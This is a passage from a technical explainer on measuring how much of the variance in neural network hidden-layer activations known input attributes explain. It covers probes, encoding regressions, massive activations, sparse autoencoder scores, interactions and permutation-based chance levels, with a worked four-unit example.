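# Analysing the hidden layers of neural networks with variance explained and low-dimensional projections

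## What hidden-layer activations are and how they are analysed

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages, using many small connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. The stages between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each input produces a pattern of numbers in every hidden layer, and researchers analyse these patterns to learn what a trained network distinguishes, such as one speaker from another in a speech model or singular from plural in a language model. They measure how much of the variation in the patterns is associated with a known property of the inputs, plot the patterns in two or three dimensions, and check which inputs produce similar patterns.

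### Units, layers and activations

A unit takes the outputs of units in the layers below it, multiplies each by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to units in higher layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented back-propagation, a procedure for finding good weights. It repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would change the gap between the actual and desired outputs, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap.

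Hidden units are the units in a network that are neither input nor output units. Training examples specify values for the input and output units but not for the hidden units. Training therefore determines what a hidden unit responds to, and researchers have to examine the network to find out what that is.

A very small network can be understood from its weights alone. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one with six input units and two hidden units to detect whether a row of zeros and ones was mirror-symmetrical. No single input unit carries any evidence about symmetry, so the hidden units had to combine them. After training, each hidden unit's weights for inputs at equal distances from the midpoint were equal in size and opposite in sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel out and leave both hidden units off, while any other row turns one of them on.

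Modern networks are too large to read that way. The speech model wav2vec2, which is small by current standards, has twelve layers with 768 hidden dimensions each. Researchers therefore look at activations across many inputs. A layer's activations for one input, written as a list, form an activation vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so each activation vector belongs to a particular position and layer.

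### The activation matrix and its total variance

An analysis starts with a trained network whose weights no longer change. The researcher runs it on many inputs, called items, such as images, sentences or pairs of objects, and records each item's activation vector at the same layer and position. These vectors form the rows of the activation matrix, which has one column per unit. The matrix can be large. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 15 short frames of sound from each utterance in a collection of audiobook recordings and treated each frame as an item, which gave them about 230,000 items.

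The researcher also labels the items. A categorical attribute, such as shape or grammatical number, is a label that takes one of a fixed set of values for every item. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, define a feature as the result of applying some function to the input. This definition covers simple properties, such as whether a sentence contains a certain phrase, and relations between parts of the input, such as whether two objects have the same colour. The labels come from the researcher, so the activations don't necessarily vary with them.

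Two steps turn the matrix into something measurable. Mean-centring subtracts from each column its own average, so that a unit's entry for an item shows how far the item moved it from its usual level. The variance of a unit is then the average of its squared centred activations, and the total variance is the sum over all units. For *n* items, with *x*ᵢⱼ the activation of unit *j* on item *i* and *m*ⱼ that unit's average:

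total variance = Σⱼ (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ)²

The total variance of a layer's activations is the average squared distance between an item's activation vector and the average vector. Because the distances are squared, units whose activations vary widely dominate the total. A unit that alternates between +10 and −10 contributes a hundred times as much as one that alternates between +1 and −1, regardless of how either unit affects the network's output.

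### A four-unit example

In an invented example, a network has a hidden layer of four units. On each trial it receives a target item and a probe item to compare with it. (The probe item is unrelated to the classifiers that researchers often call probes, which are called decoders below.) Each item belongs to category A or B, and the network must output whether the two categories match.

| Probe item | Target item | Match | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
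|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes | +3 | +2 | +1 | noise |
| A | B | no | +3 | −2 | −1 | noise |
| B | A | no | −3 | +2 | −1 | noise |
| B | B | yes | −3 | −2 | +1 | noise |

Unit 1 depends on the category of the probe item, unit 2 on the category of the target item, and unit 3 on whether the two categories match. Unit 4 fluctuates around zero with a variance of 6 and is unrelated to the items. The four kinds of trial occur equally often, so every column already averages zero and centring doesn't change it. (If unit 2 had taken the values 102 and 98, centring would have changed them to the +2 and −2 in the table.) Unit 1 is always 3 away from its average, so its variance is 9. Unit 2 has a variance of 4 and unit 3 a variance of 1. The total variance is 9 + 4 + 1 + 6 = 20.

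Unit 3 is the only unit whose sign alone gives the right answer, and it varies least of the four.

### Decoders and encoding regressions

An analyst can predict in either direction between activations and attributes. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) set out this choice in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. A decoder maps the activations (X) to the attribute (Y), predicting an item's category from its activation vector. An encoding regression maps Y to X, predicting the activations from the category.

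Most work on networks has used decoders, usually called probes or probing classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts them among the most widely used tools in the field. A linear probe, the common kind, computes one weighted sum of the activations for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. The analyst fits the probe's weights on some items and tests it on others, without changing the network.

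A linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of activations, tests whether information is in a form that a simple readout can use. A decoder of unlimited power could extract from the raw input anything it could extract from a later layer, because each layer only reworks what the previous one passes on and so can't hold more information about the input. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", since an object's identity can in principle be decoded from the retina even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrated the difference by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time to run only from the picture.

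A decoder's score depends only on how well it can tell the categories apart, so it can be perfect even when the attribute accounts for a small share of the variance in the layer's activations. An encoding regression predicts all of the layer's activations from the attribute, and its score, R², is the share of their total variance that the attribute predicts. For a single categorical attribute, the best prediction for each category is its average activation vector.

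In real networks, a feature can be decoded more accurately than another yet explain less of the variance in the activations. When Shen and colleagues trained decoders on wav2vec2, they recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound being uttered with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These percentages can't be compared to judge which feature is more prominent, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. The researchers then predicted the activations from a set of descriptions of the input (speaker, speech sounds, acoustics, words and grammar), removed one description at a time, refitted the regression and measured how much more variance went unexplained. At every layer, removing the speech sounds left more variance unexplained than removing the speaker.

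The contrast was sharper in a version of the model trained further to identify speakers. In its upper layers, removing the speaker labels left nearly all the variance unexplained, while removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet a decoder could still identify the speech sounds from those layers much more accurately than by always guessing the most common one, so a tiny fraction of the variance still carried that information.

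Encoding regressions also handle correlated attributes more easily than decoders do. Many words occur almost always as the same part of speech, so a decoder that appears to find grammar may be recognising words. With both in one regression, the analyst can measure what grammar adds once the words are known. Shen and colleagues found that it added something in wav2vec2 and in the text model BERT, though less than the words did.

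One weakness of this method is that a richer description of the input tends to explain more variance merely because it is richer. Ivanova and colleagues give an extreme example: a description that lists every letter of every word in a sentence would almost certainly explain more variance than one that lists only grammatical labels, but the analyst would learn very little from it. The variance explained also depends on which attributes the analyst thought to include. Neither predicting activations from attributes nor decoding attributes from activations shows that the network uses those attributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states this limit for decoders, and Shen and colleagues state it for their own regressions. Testing whether the network uses an attribute requires altering the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

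### Early work

Research of this kind is about as old as back-propagation. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and one of twelve relationships, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was Italian or who was old. The network was trained on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it got all four held-out facts right in one training run and three in the other. After training, Hinton examined the weights into the six hidden units that stood for the first person. One unit mainly separated English from Italian, another tracked generation and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of the six encoded sex, probably because each relationship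 word already fixes the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex does not help.

Hinton could inspect six units one by one, but Jeffrey Elman had seventy to analyse. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) described networks that feed their hidden activations back to themselves at the next step, which gives them a memory of what came before. In *Distributed Representations*, Elman (1991) trained one to predict the next word of sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats" and plotted its activations along principal components, which are new axes ordered by how much of the variance lies along them. On the second component, sentences with singular and plural subjects took separate paths, stayed apart through an intervening clause and merged after the main verb, when number no longer affects what can follow. The plot that showed how deeply one clause was embedded in another used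 the first component and the eleventh, which is far down the order. Activations can also carry distinctions that a network does not need. Elman noticed that the network kept successive clauses distinct in some sentences where the prediction task did not require it. Plots like these became ordinary practice. In *Learning to See Analogies*, a thesis on a network that solves analogy problems, Blank (1997) explains them as a standard tool and interprets clusters of points as categories that the network has presumably discovered.

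Decoders came from neuroscience, where researchers had been training classifiers on recordings of brain activity since the early 2000s. In 2016 several groups applied the idea to artificial networks, including Alain and Bengio, who compared their decoders to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the decoders' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers, and it rarely rose along the way. They also found a weakness in the method, which is that decoding error can fall across layers that have not been trained. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2%. In 2021 Belinkov described decoders as a prominent way of analysing language models in *Probing Classifiers*, a review largely concerned with the shortcomings of decoders. Encoding regressions,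 long familiar in brain research, have been used much less on artificial networks.

### Variance as a sign of importance

Elman argued for using principal components partly because people can't visualise seventy dimensions. He also thought that the variance along each component lets analysts focus on dimensions that may be especially significant. Ivanova and colleagues reason similarly about encoding regressions, inferring that if one description of the input explains more variance than another, it is probably closer to what the network represents. Both assume that variance explained "is a good proxy for the importance of a signal", an assumption that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) find behind many common analyses in *Representation biases*.

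The assumption has some support, because a signal that changes the activations of many units by a large amount is easy for later layers to pick up and less likely to be obscured by noise. But later layers multiply activations by weights, so a large weight can make up for a small signal. In the four-unit example, an output unit that received input only from unit 3 would be right on every trial, however much the other three units varied.

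Testing the assumption that variance tracks importance requires a measure of importance that does not depend on variance. In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues used an attribute's computational role, meaning what it contributes to the desired output once the network has computed its value. They trained networks to output several unrelated attributes, each through a separate output, so that every attribute had the same role by design. If variance tracked importance, the attributes should account for similar amounts of variance.

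## Choosing the items, layer and position, and handling dominant directions

A share of variance is a fraction of a total, and that total depends on the inputs, layer and token position the researcher chooses, and on any averaging or rescaling before the analysis. The same attribute in the same network can therefore account for a quarter of the variance or for more than half. In large language models, a few extremely large activation values can also account for almost all of the total.

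### The items

In the four-unit example, the four kinds of trial occur equally often, and the probe item's category accounts for 9 of the total variance of 20, or 45%. If the researcher instead draws the probe item from category A on 90% of trials, unit 1 is at +3 most of the time, so its variance falls to 3.24 and the total to 14.24. The probe item's category then accounts for only 23% of the variance, although the network is the same.

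If every probe item comes from category A, unit 1 never changes and the probe item's category accounts for none of the variance. The target item matches exactly when it belongs to A, so "target category" and "match" divide the trials identically. The remaining variance is 11, and either label accounts for 5 of it, or 45%. With balanced items, the target's category accounts for 20% and the match for 5%. A researcher who constructs the items can avoid this by including every combination of attributes equally often. Natural text rarely contains such a balance, so the analysis has to separate correlated attributes.

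### The layer and the token position

Activations usually differ in size between layers, so pooling layers gives those with larger activations more weight. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model. They recorded activations at two points in each layer, stacked all 64 sets into one matrix and subtracted a single mean. This gave them common axes for following an input through the network, but it also meant that differences between layers counted as variance. Activations grew with depth, so the later layers had the most influence on the principal components. They found that later layers needed fewer components to reach a given share of variance explained, which may be partly due to the pooling.

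They used only the last token of each passage. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the only position whose activations can depend on the whole passage. Other designs need an average over positions. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b played a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for up to 15 rounds, then must name the biased one. The model wrote out its reasoning in each round, and the length varied, so no fixed position was comparable across rounds. The researchers therefore averaged the activations over the last five tokens of the reasoning. They plotted layer 1 of 24 because decoders predicted the model's choice of button well from it.

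Averaging over tokens reduces the variance that comes from differences between tokens. If the noise in unit 4 were independent across five tokens, averaging would cut its variance from 6 to 1.2 and raise the share of variance explained by the probe item's category from 45% to 59%. Noise at neighbouring tokens is usually correlated, so the real effect would be smaller. Averaging also dilutes anything the network encodes at only one of the five tokens.

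### Averaging by condition

Guiomar and colleagues wanted to see how the activations moved from round to round as the evidence changed. They explain that a principal component analysis of all the activations would have obscured this movement by mixing variance from games, layers and conditions. So for each combination of round, chosen button, reasoning effort (low or high) and layer, they averaged the activation vectors from all the games in which the model chose that button in that round. With 16 rounds (including the final answer), 4 buttons, 2 levels of effort and 24 layers, this gave 3,072 average vectors. Each analysis used one layer and one level of effort, which left 64 vectors as rows.

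The first four components accounted for about 64% of the variance at low effort and 61% at high effort. These are shares of the variance among 64 averages, in which most of the differences between individual games had cancelled out. Averaging in the four-unit example would likewise remove unit 4's noise, reduce the total variance from 20 to 14 and raise the share of the probe item's category from 45% to 64%. Averaging suits a question about conditions, but the resulting percentage can't be compared with one computed on single items.

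Averaging also gives a rare condition as much weight as a common one. At each level of effort, 50 games of 16 rounds supplied 800 vectors for the 64 averages, or about a dozen per average. A button that the model seldom chose in a given round therefore gets a noisier average. The first component explained 28% of the variance at low effort and 20% at high effort. Guiomar and colleagues regard the more even spread at high effort as consistent with richer round-by-round dynamics, but noisier averages would also spread the variance more evenly.

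### Centring and scaling

Skipping mean-centring means measuring distance from zero instead of from the average. If unit 2 took the values 102 and 98, its average squared activation would be 10,004, or 99.8% of the uncentred total. After centring, the unit would account for 20%, as before.

Standardising also divides each centred unit by its standard deviation, so that every unit has a variance of 1. The total variance then equals the number of units, and in the four-unit example each unit would account for 25% of it. The share of the match would rise from 5% to 25%, and the noise in unit 4 would count for as much as the category of the probe item. A researcher who standardises treats the relative sizes of the units' variances as uninformative, which is a large assumption when the question is whether variance indicates importance.

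### Massive activations

The reason to rescale activations is that, in some networks, a few units dominate the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called such units "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. They examined cosine similarity, a standard measure that uses the angle between two activation vectors to determine how alike they are. In the later layers of four language models, one to five units out of 768 largely determined it. In the last layer of XLNet, one unit had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. After the researchers removed that unit, the recalculated similarities explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. The rogue dimensions had less influence on the models' predictions than on cosine similarity.

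Later research called extreme values like these massive activations. They appear in a few units at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how they arise in the Llama and Qwen families of language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks, and each block adds its output to this vector. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few units. Most later blocks add 100 to 1,000 times less to those units, so the huge values persist until a late block adds similar values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks introduces them and the 62nd cancels them.

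Massive activations have a function in attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Each attention head distributes a fixed amount of weight over the tokens, and many heads put much of it on one early token regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and one explanation is that it absorbs weight not needed elsewhere. Sun and colleagues explain that massive activations make sinks possible because the model rescales each token's vector to a standard length before each block. After rescaling, a vector with a few huge entries is almost the same whatever the text, so attention heads can use it like a fixed parameter to form a sink. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also describes massive activations as "fixed but important biases".

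A massive activation can dominate the variance even if it occurs on only a few items. Suppose unit 4 in the four-unit example jumps by 200 on one trial in a hundred. That adds 200² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 396 to its variance and raises the total from 20 to 416, so unit 4 now accounts for 97% of the variance. The share explained by the probe item's category falls from 45% to 2%, although the other 99 trials are unchanged.

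### The first component's share by layer

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured this effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model with 12 layers of 768 dimensions. They ran the model on 88 articles and calculated the share of variance along the first principal component, then did the same for three untrained copies with random weights.

| Where in Pythia-160M | Trained | Untrained copies |
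|---|---|---|
| Embedding (input to the first layer) | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained copies had the same architecture and received the same text, so the dominance in the middle layers must come from training. The copies also provide a baseline for smaller shares. If the variance were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, each would hold 0.13%, but an untrained network puts about 4% along its first component. A share of 5% is therefore no sign that a network has learned anything.

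The dominant component explains so much of the variance that every other component looks negligible. At layer 6, the second component explains 0.7% of the total variance, but 9% of the variance that remains once the first is removed.

Whether the first token is responsible for the dominant direction depends on the model. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. It stayed at 88% in Pythia-160M and at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which both have massive activations at other positions too. The result in Llama also depended on the special token that the software normally inserts at the start of each text. Without it, excluding the first position only reduced the share from 98% to 91%.

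Text length also matters, because first tokens make up a larger share of the tokens in shorter texts. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the first component explained 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with passages of 512 and 33% with passages of 2,049.

### How a dominant component hides errors

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show how this affects a score based on variance. An SAE is a model trained to rebuild activation vectors by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something meaningful. The SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 has 3,072 directions and uses at most 64 per token.

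Researchers commonly judge an SAE by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With *x* an activation vector, *x̂* the SAE's reconstruction and *m* the average activation vector:

FVU = average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / average of ‖*x* − *m*‖²

The variance explained is 1 − FVU. Now let *w* be the first component's share of the variance. The first component is perpendicular to all the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error is the sum of the squared error along it and the squared error in the remaining directions. The same holds for the total variance. The overall FVU is therefore a weighted average:

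FVU(total) = *w* × FVU(first component) + (1 − *w*) × FVU(rest)

SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. That leaves:

FVU(rest) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − *w*)

The overall score thus understates the error outside the first component by a factor of about 1/(1 − *w*). In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 99.888%, so 0.112% of the variance lies outside the first component. The SAE fails to explain 0.037% of the total variance, almost all of it outside the first component. It therefore explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 0.037/0.112, or 33%, of the variance outside the first component. The score understates the error about 890-fold in Qwen-2.5-7B and about threefold in Gemma-2-9B, where the first component holds 69% of the variance.

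The same arithmetic applies to attributes. If the first component holds 97% of the variance and is unrelated to grammatical number, then grammatical number can explain a third of the remaining variance and still explain only 1% of the total.

Delisle and Tan found that the dominant component also distorts a measure of importance that does not use variance. They removed one SAE direction at a time from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model's predictions became. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important directions by this measure had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 directions picked at random.

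This happens because an SAE can rebuild the first component in many ways. It can use one direction along the component, or two that lean 60° away from it on opposite sides. To rebuild a value of 100 with two directions, the SAE adds 100 of each. Half of each contribution lies along the component, and the sideways parts, about 87 each, cancel out. Removing one of the two leaves a sideways error of 87 in a direction where the original activation had nothing. The damage makes the removed direction look important, although it was an arbitrary product of that training run. Removing only the sideways parts of the top-ranked directions in four models reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

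Their correction, which they call bypass, subtracts each activation's projection on the first component, trains the SAE on the remainder and adds the projection back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 directions with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside the first component fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models tested. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstruction also harmed its predictions 44% less than without bypass. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but in Qwen reconstruction improved nearly as much when the SAE used one fewer direction to offset this. The corrected SAE still left 22% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, and only 44–68% of all directions had a match in another run.

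### What each remedy discards

Dropping the first position is the simplest remedy, and it leaves the other activations unchanged. It fails where massive activations also occur elsewhere, as in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more general version drops every token whose activation vector is unusually long. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors cut the first component's share of the variance from 99% to 2.5%. This discards everything the network encodes at those tokens, and the results hold only for the tokens that remain. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on GPT-2 without the long vectors and tested it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance.

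Standardising the units keeps every item. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it, and in their models it brought cosine similarities closer to people's judgements of word similarity. But it amplifies units that hardly vary, and it doesn't fix the problem of units with massive activations. In the example where unit 4 jumps by 200, ordinary fluctuation accounts for 6 of the unit's variance of 402. Standardising shrinks the jumps and the ordinary fluctuation by the same factor, so the rare jumps still account for almost all of the unit's variation and any information in its ordinary values remains hidden.

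Whitening applies the same idea to principal components, scaling them to nearly equal variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B it reduced an SAE's error outside the first component by 39%, about as much as bypass did, but it multiplied the total error by 2.4.

Another option is to rescale each item's vector to the same length. The model does something similar before each block, so rescaling arguably shows the activations as later layers receive them. For one published GPT-2 SAE, it reduced the understatement of error from 11-fold to almost nothing. However, it discards differences in length between token vectors, and where a token has a massive activation, it shrinks all the other values in that token's vector almost to zero.

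Removing the first component keeps all the items and the relative sizes of the remaining variances, so it is the best suited to measuring attribute shares. It discards more information about some attributes than others. Delisle and Tan trained decoders to classify the sentiment, topic or emotion of texts. In all eight models tested, removing the first component changed the decoders' average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, even where that component held over 95% of the variance. The loss was greater for a token's position. In Gemma-2-9B, the R² for predicting position fell from 0.97 with the full activations to 0.68 without the first component.

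Each remedy is safer on recorded activations than in a running model, where deleting the dominant component can badly damage the model's predictions. Designers can also prevent the problem. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations do not form in a transformer that has explicit parameters to do the same job. In the image model DINOv2, adding a few spare input tokens, called registers, cut the first component's share of the variance at the image positions from 96% to 4%.

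Before removing the first component, an analyst should check that it reflects massive activations. In a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component's value at each token had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector. In the original four-unit example, however, the first component is unit 1, and removing it would delete the probe item's category from the analysis.

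## Measuring the variance that a categorical attribute explains

A categorical attribute explains much of the variance when the activation vectors of items differ much less within categories than between them. To measure this, an analyst compares the average vector of each category with the vectors of the individual items. A regression that predicts the activations from the labels gives the same answer and can also handle several attributes at once.

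### Category centres and sums of squares

The analyst groups the items by label and averages the activation vectors in each group. These averages are the category centres. Let *x*ᵢ be the activation vector of item *i*, *m* the average over all items, and *g*ᵢ the centre of the category that item *i* belongs to. The item's deviation from the overall average then has two parts:

*x*ᵢ − *m* = (*g*ᵢ − *m*) + (*x*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)

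Next, the analyst squares the lengths of these vectors and adds them up over all items. Squaring a sum also produces cross terms, but here they cancel, because the deviations from a category's centre add up to zero within that category. That leaves:

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*‖² = Σᵢ ‖*g*ᵢ − *m*‖² + Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ‖²

The left side is the total sum of squares. On the right are the between-group sum, which depends only on the centres, and the within-group sum, which is the scatter of items around their centres. The variance explained is:

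R² = between-group sum / total sum

Statisticians know this calculation as analysis of variance, and they often write the share as η² (eta-squared).

Suppose the network in the four-unit example runs on 1,000 trials, 250 of each kind. The total variance is 20, so the total sum of squares is 20,000. On trials where the probe item belongs to category A, unit 1 is always at +3. Units 2 and 3 are positive on half of those trials and negative on the rest, so they average zero, and the noise in unit 4 averages close to zero. The centre for A is therefore (3, 0, 0, 0) and the centre for B is (−3, 0, 0, 0). Both are 3 from the overall average, so the between-group sum of squares is 1,000 × 9 = 9,000, or 45% of the total.

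| Attribute | Category centres | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe item's category | (±3, 0, 0, 0) | 9,000 | 45% |
| Target item's category | (0, ±2, 0, 0) | 4,000 | 20% |
| Match | (0, 0, ±1, 0) | 1,000 | 5% |
| Residual (noise in unit 4) | none | 6,000 | 30% |

### The same share from a regression

A regression needs numeric inputs, so the analyst converts each label into a one-hot code, which has one column per category, with a 1 in the column for the item's category and 0 in the others. The regression fits one vector per category to minimise the squared distance between predicted and actual activations. Because each item has a single 1, its prediction is its category's vector. The total error is therefore a sum of one term per category, and each term is smallest when the category's vector is the average activation of its items. These averages are the category centres,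 so the error is the within-group sum of squares and the regression's R² equals the between-group share of the variance.

One-hot codes let the regression predict any vector for each value of an attribute. This matters when the attribute has three or more values. Coding circle, square and triangle as 1, 2 and 3, for example, would force their predicted vectors to be equally spaced along a straight line.

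The analyst should add up the squared errors over all items before dividing by the total sum of squares. For example, a single unit might have activations of 5 and 1 for the two items in category A, and −5 and −1 for the two in category B. The category centres are 3 and −3, so every item has a squared error of 4. The errors add up to 16 and the total sum of squares is 52, which gives an R² of 69%. Dividing item by item instead gives error ratios of 4/25 for the items at 5 and −5, and 4/1 for those at 1 and −1. These ratios average 2.08, which gives a nonsensical R² of −108%, because items near the overall average have tiny denominators. The formula printed by Lampinen and colleagues averages per-item ratios, although they describe the measure as a share of the total variance.

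### Interactions

With two attributes, the regression has two sets of one-hot columns, and it predicts each item's activations by adding a vector for the probe item's category to a vector for the target item's category. In the four-unit example, this reproduces units 1 and 2 exactly. Unit 3 averages zero within each probe category and each target category, so the regression predicts zero for it on every trial. The regression explains 45% + 20% = 65% of the variance, and adding more trials would not raise that percentage.

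An interaction is an effect of the combination of two attributes beyond the sum of their separate effects. Whether two categories match is a pure interaction, because knowing only one of them doesn't help predict a match. The analyst can capture it by adding match as a third attribute or by giving each of the four combinations its own label. Either change raises the variance explained to 70%, and the remaining 30% is noise.

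Giving every combination its own label also works when the analyst doesn't know which interaction to look for. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report whether an odd number of four binary inputs were on, which a network can compute in several ways. The researchers gave each of the 16 possible input patterns its own label, so the regression could capture any intermediate result computed from those inputs alone.

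Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured interactions in six language models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They took 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's activation vectors separately for its two uses. They then split each average into four parts:

average for a word in a class = overall average + word effect + class effect + interaction

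The word effect is what all uses of "walk" have in common, the class effect is what verbs have in common, and the interaction is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. With standardised units, the word effect accounted for 66–85% of the variance among these averages in the final layer, the class effect for 4–8% and the interaction for 10–25%.

These percentages leave out the variation between different occurrences of the same word in the same class. Houghton and colleagues also calculated percentages of the variance of individual tokens, and added a second comparison, of nouns used as subjects with nouns used as objects. The word then explained 19–38% of the variance, the class 1–3% and their interaction 2–8%. The remaining 56–72% depended on the particular context.

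The interaction also contained usable information. The researchers removed the word effect and the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained decoders to tell each word's noun uses from its verb uses. In the largest models of the two families, the decoders were right 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An additive analysis would have counted this information as unexplained variance.

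Activations can show an interaction even when the task has none. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which words and classes had strictly additive effects. Networks with the non-linear units that most modern networks use still showed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected from false alarms alone. The interaction was small, with a median of 0.6% of the variance among the averages in the widest networks. Such units produce interactions by themselves because a non-linear function of a sum is generally not a sum of separate functions.

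### Chance level

Any grouping of the items explains some variance, because the averages of randomly chosen groups differ a little. The expected amount follows from a standard result about sampling. Let *S*² be the total sum of squares divided by *N* − 1. The average of *n* items drawn at random from *N* lies at an expected squared distance of *S*²(1/*n* − 1/*N*) from the overall average. The between-group sum counts this distance once for each of the *n* items, which gives *S*²(1 − *n*/*N*). Adding this up over *C* categories, whose sizes sum to *N*, gives *S*²(*C* − 1). Dividing by the total sum of squares yields:

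chance level = (*C* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

With 50 categories and 1,000 items, randomly shuffled labels explain 49/999 = 4.9% of the variance on average. With two categories and 1,000 items, they explain 0.1%, so the 5% for match in the four-unit example is far above chance. If every item has its own category, the labels always explain 100% of the variance, so the figure is uninformative. An analyst therefore can't directly compare the raw shares of variance explained by an attribute with hundreds of values, such as the word, and one with two, such as grammatical number.

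The formula doesn't include the number of units, so the chance level is the same for wide and narrow layers. But the results of single shuffles vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance, which is one reason to run the shuffles as well as calculating their average.

A permutation test does this. The analyst shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the variance explained after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as large as with the real labels. The p-value is:

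*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 = 0.0099, however much variance the attribute explains. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles.

The shuffle should break only the link that the analyst wants to test. When Houghton and colleagues tested their decoders, they shuffled the noun and verb labels within each word, so every word kept its own number of noun and verb uses. Similarly, if the attribute is the speaker and each recording supplies 15 frames of sound, those frames share a label but also resemble each other for reasons other than the speaker. Shuffling the labels frame by frame breaks up those other resemblances too, and so underestimates the chance level. Shuffling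 the labels of whole recordings avoids this.

### Scoring on new items

The calculation overstates an attribute's share of the variance because the category centres fit chance variation in the items used to compute them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted their regressions on one set of items and scored them on another. The score on new items can be negative, which means that the category centres predicted those items less accurately than the overall average did.

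If 50 categories of 20 items each have nothing to do with the activations, each category's average still misses the true average by a squared distance of about one twentieth of the variance. On new items, this error adds to the ordinary scatter, so the total squared error is about 105% of the variance and R² is about −5%. On the items used to fit them, the same labels score +4.9%. On average, the true share of variance explained lies between the two scores, and a wide gap between them indicates that there are too few items per category.

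Houghton and colleagues corrected for noise in another way. An average over a dozen or so occurrences of a word contains some noise, and squaring its length turns that noise into apparent variance. They split the occurrences into two halves, estimated each effect in each half, and multiplied the two estimates instead of squaring one. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average. They checked the method on simulated vectors with 24 observations per combination. The median estimate was 10.07% when they planted an interaction of 10%, and 0.00% when they planted none. Increasing the noise to 50 times the variance between words and classes hardly changed these values.

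### Marginal and partial shares

Attributes often occur together, and then the share that one of them explains alone includes variance that belongs to another. The analyst can calculate two shares for each attribute:

marginal share = variance explained by the attribute alone / total variance

partial share = (variance explained by all attributes − variance explained by all the others) / total variance

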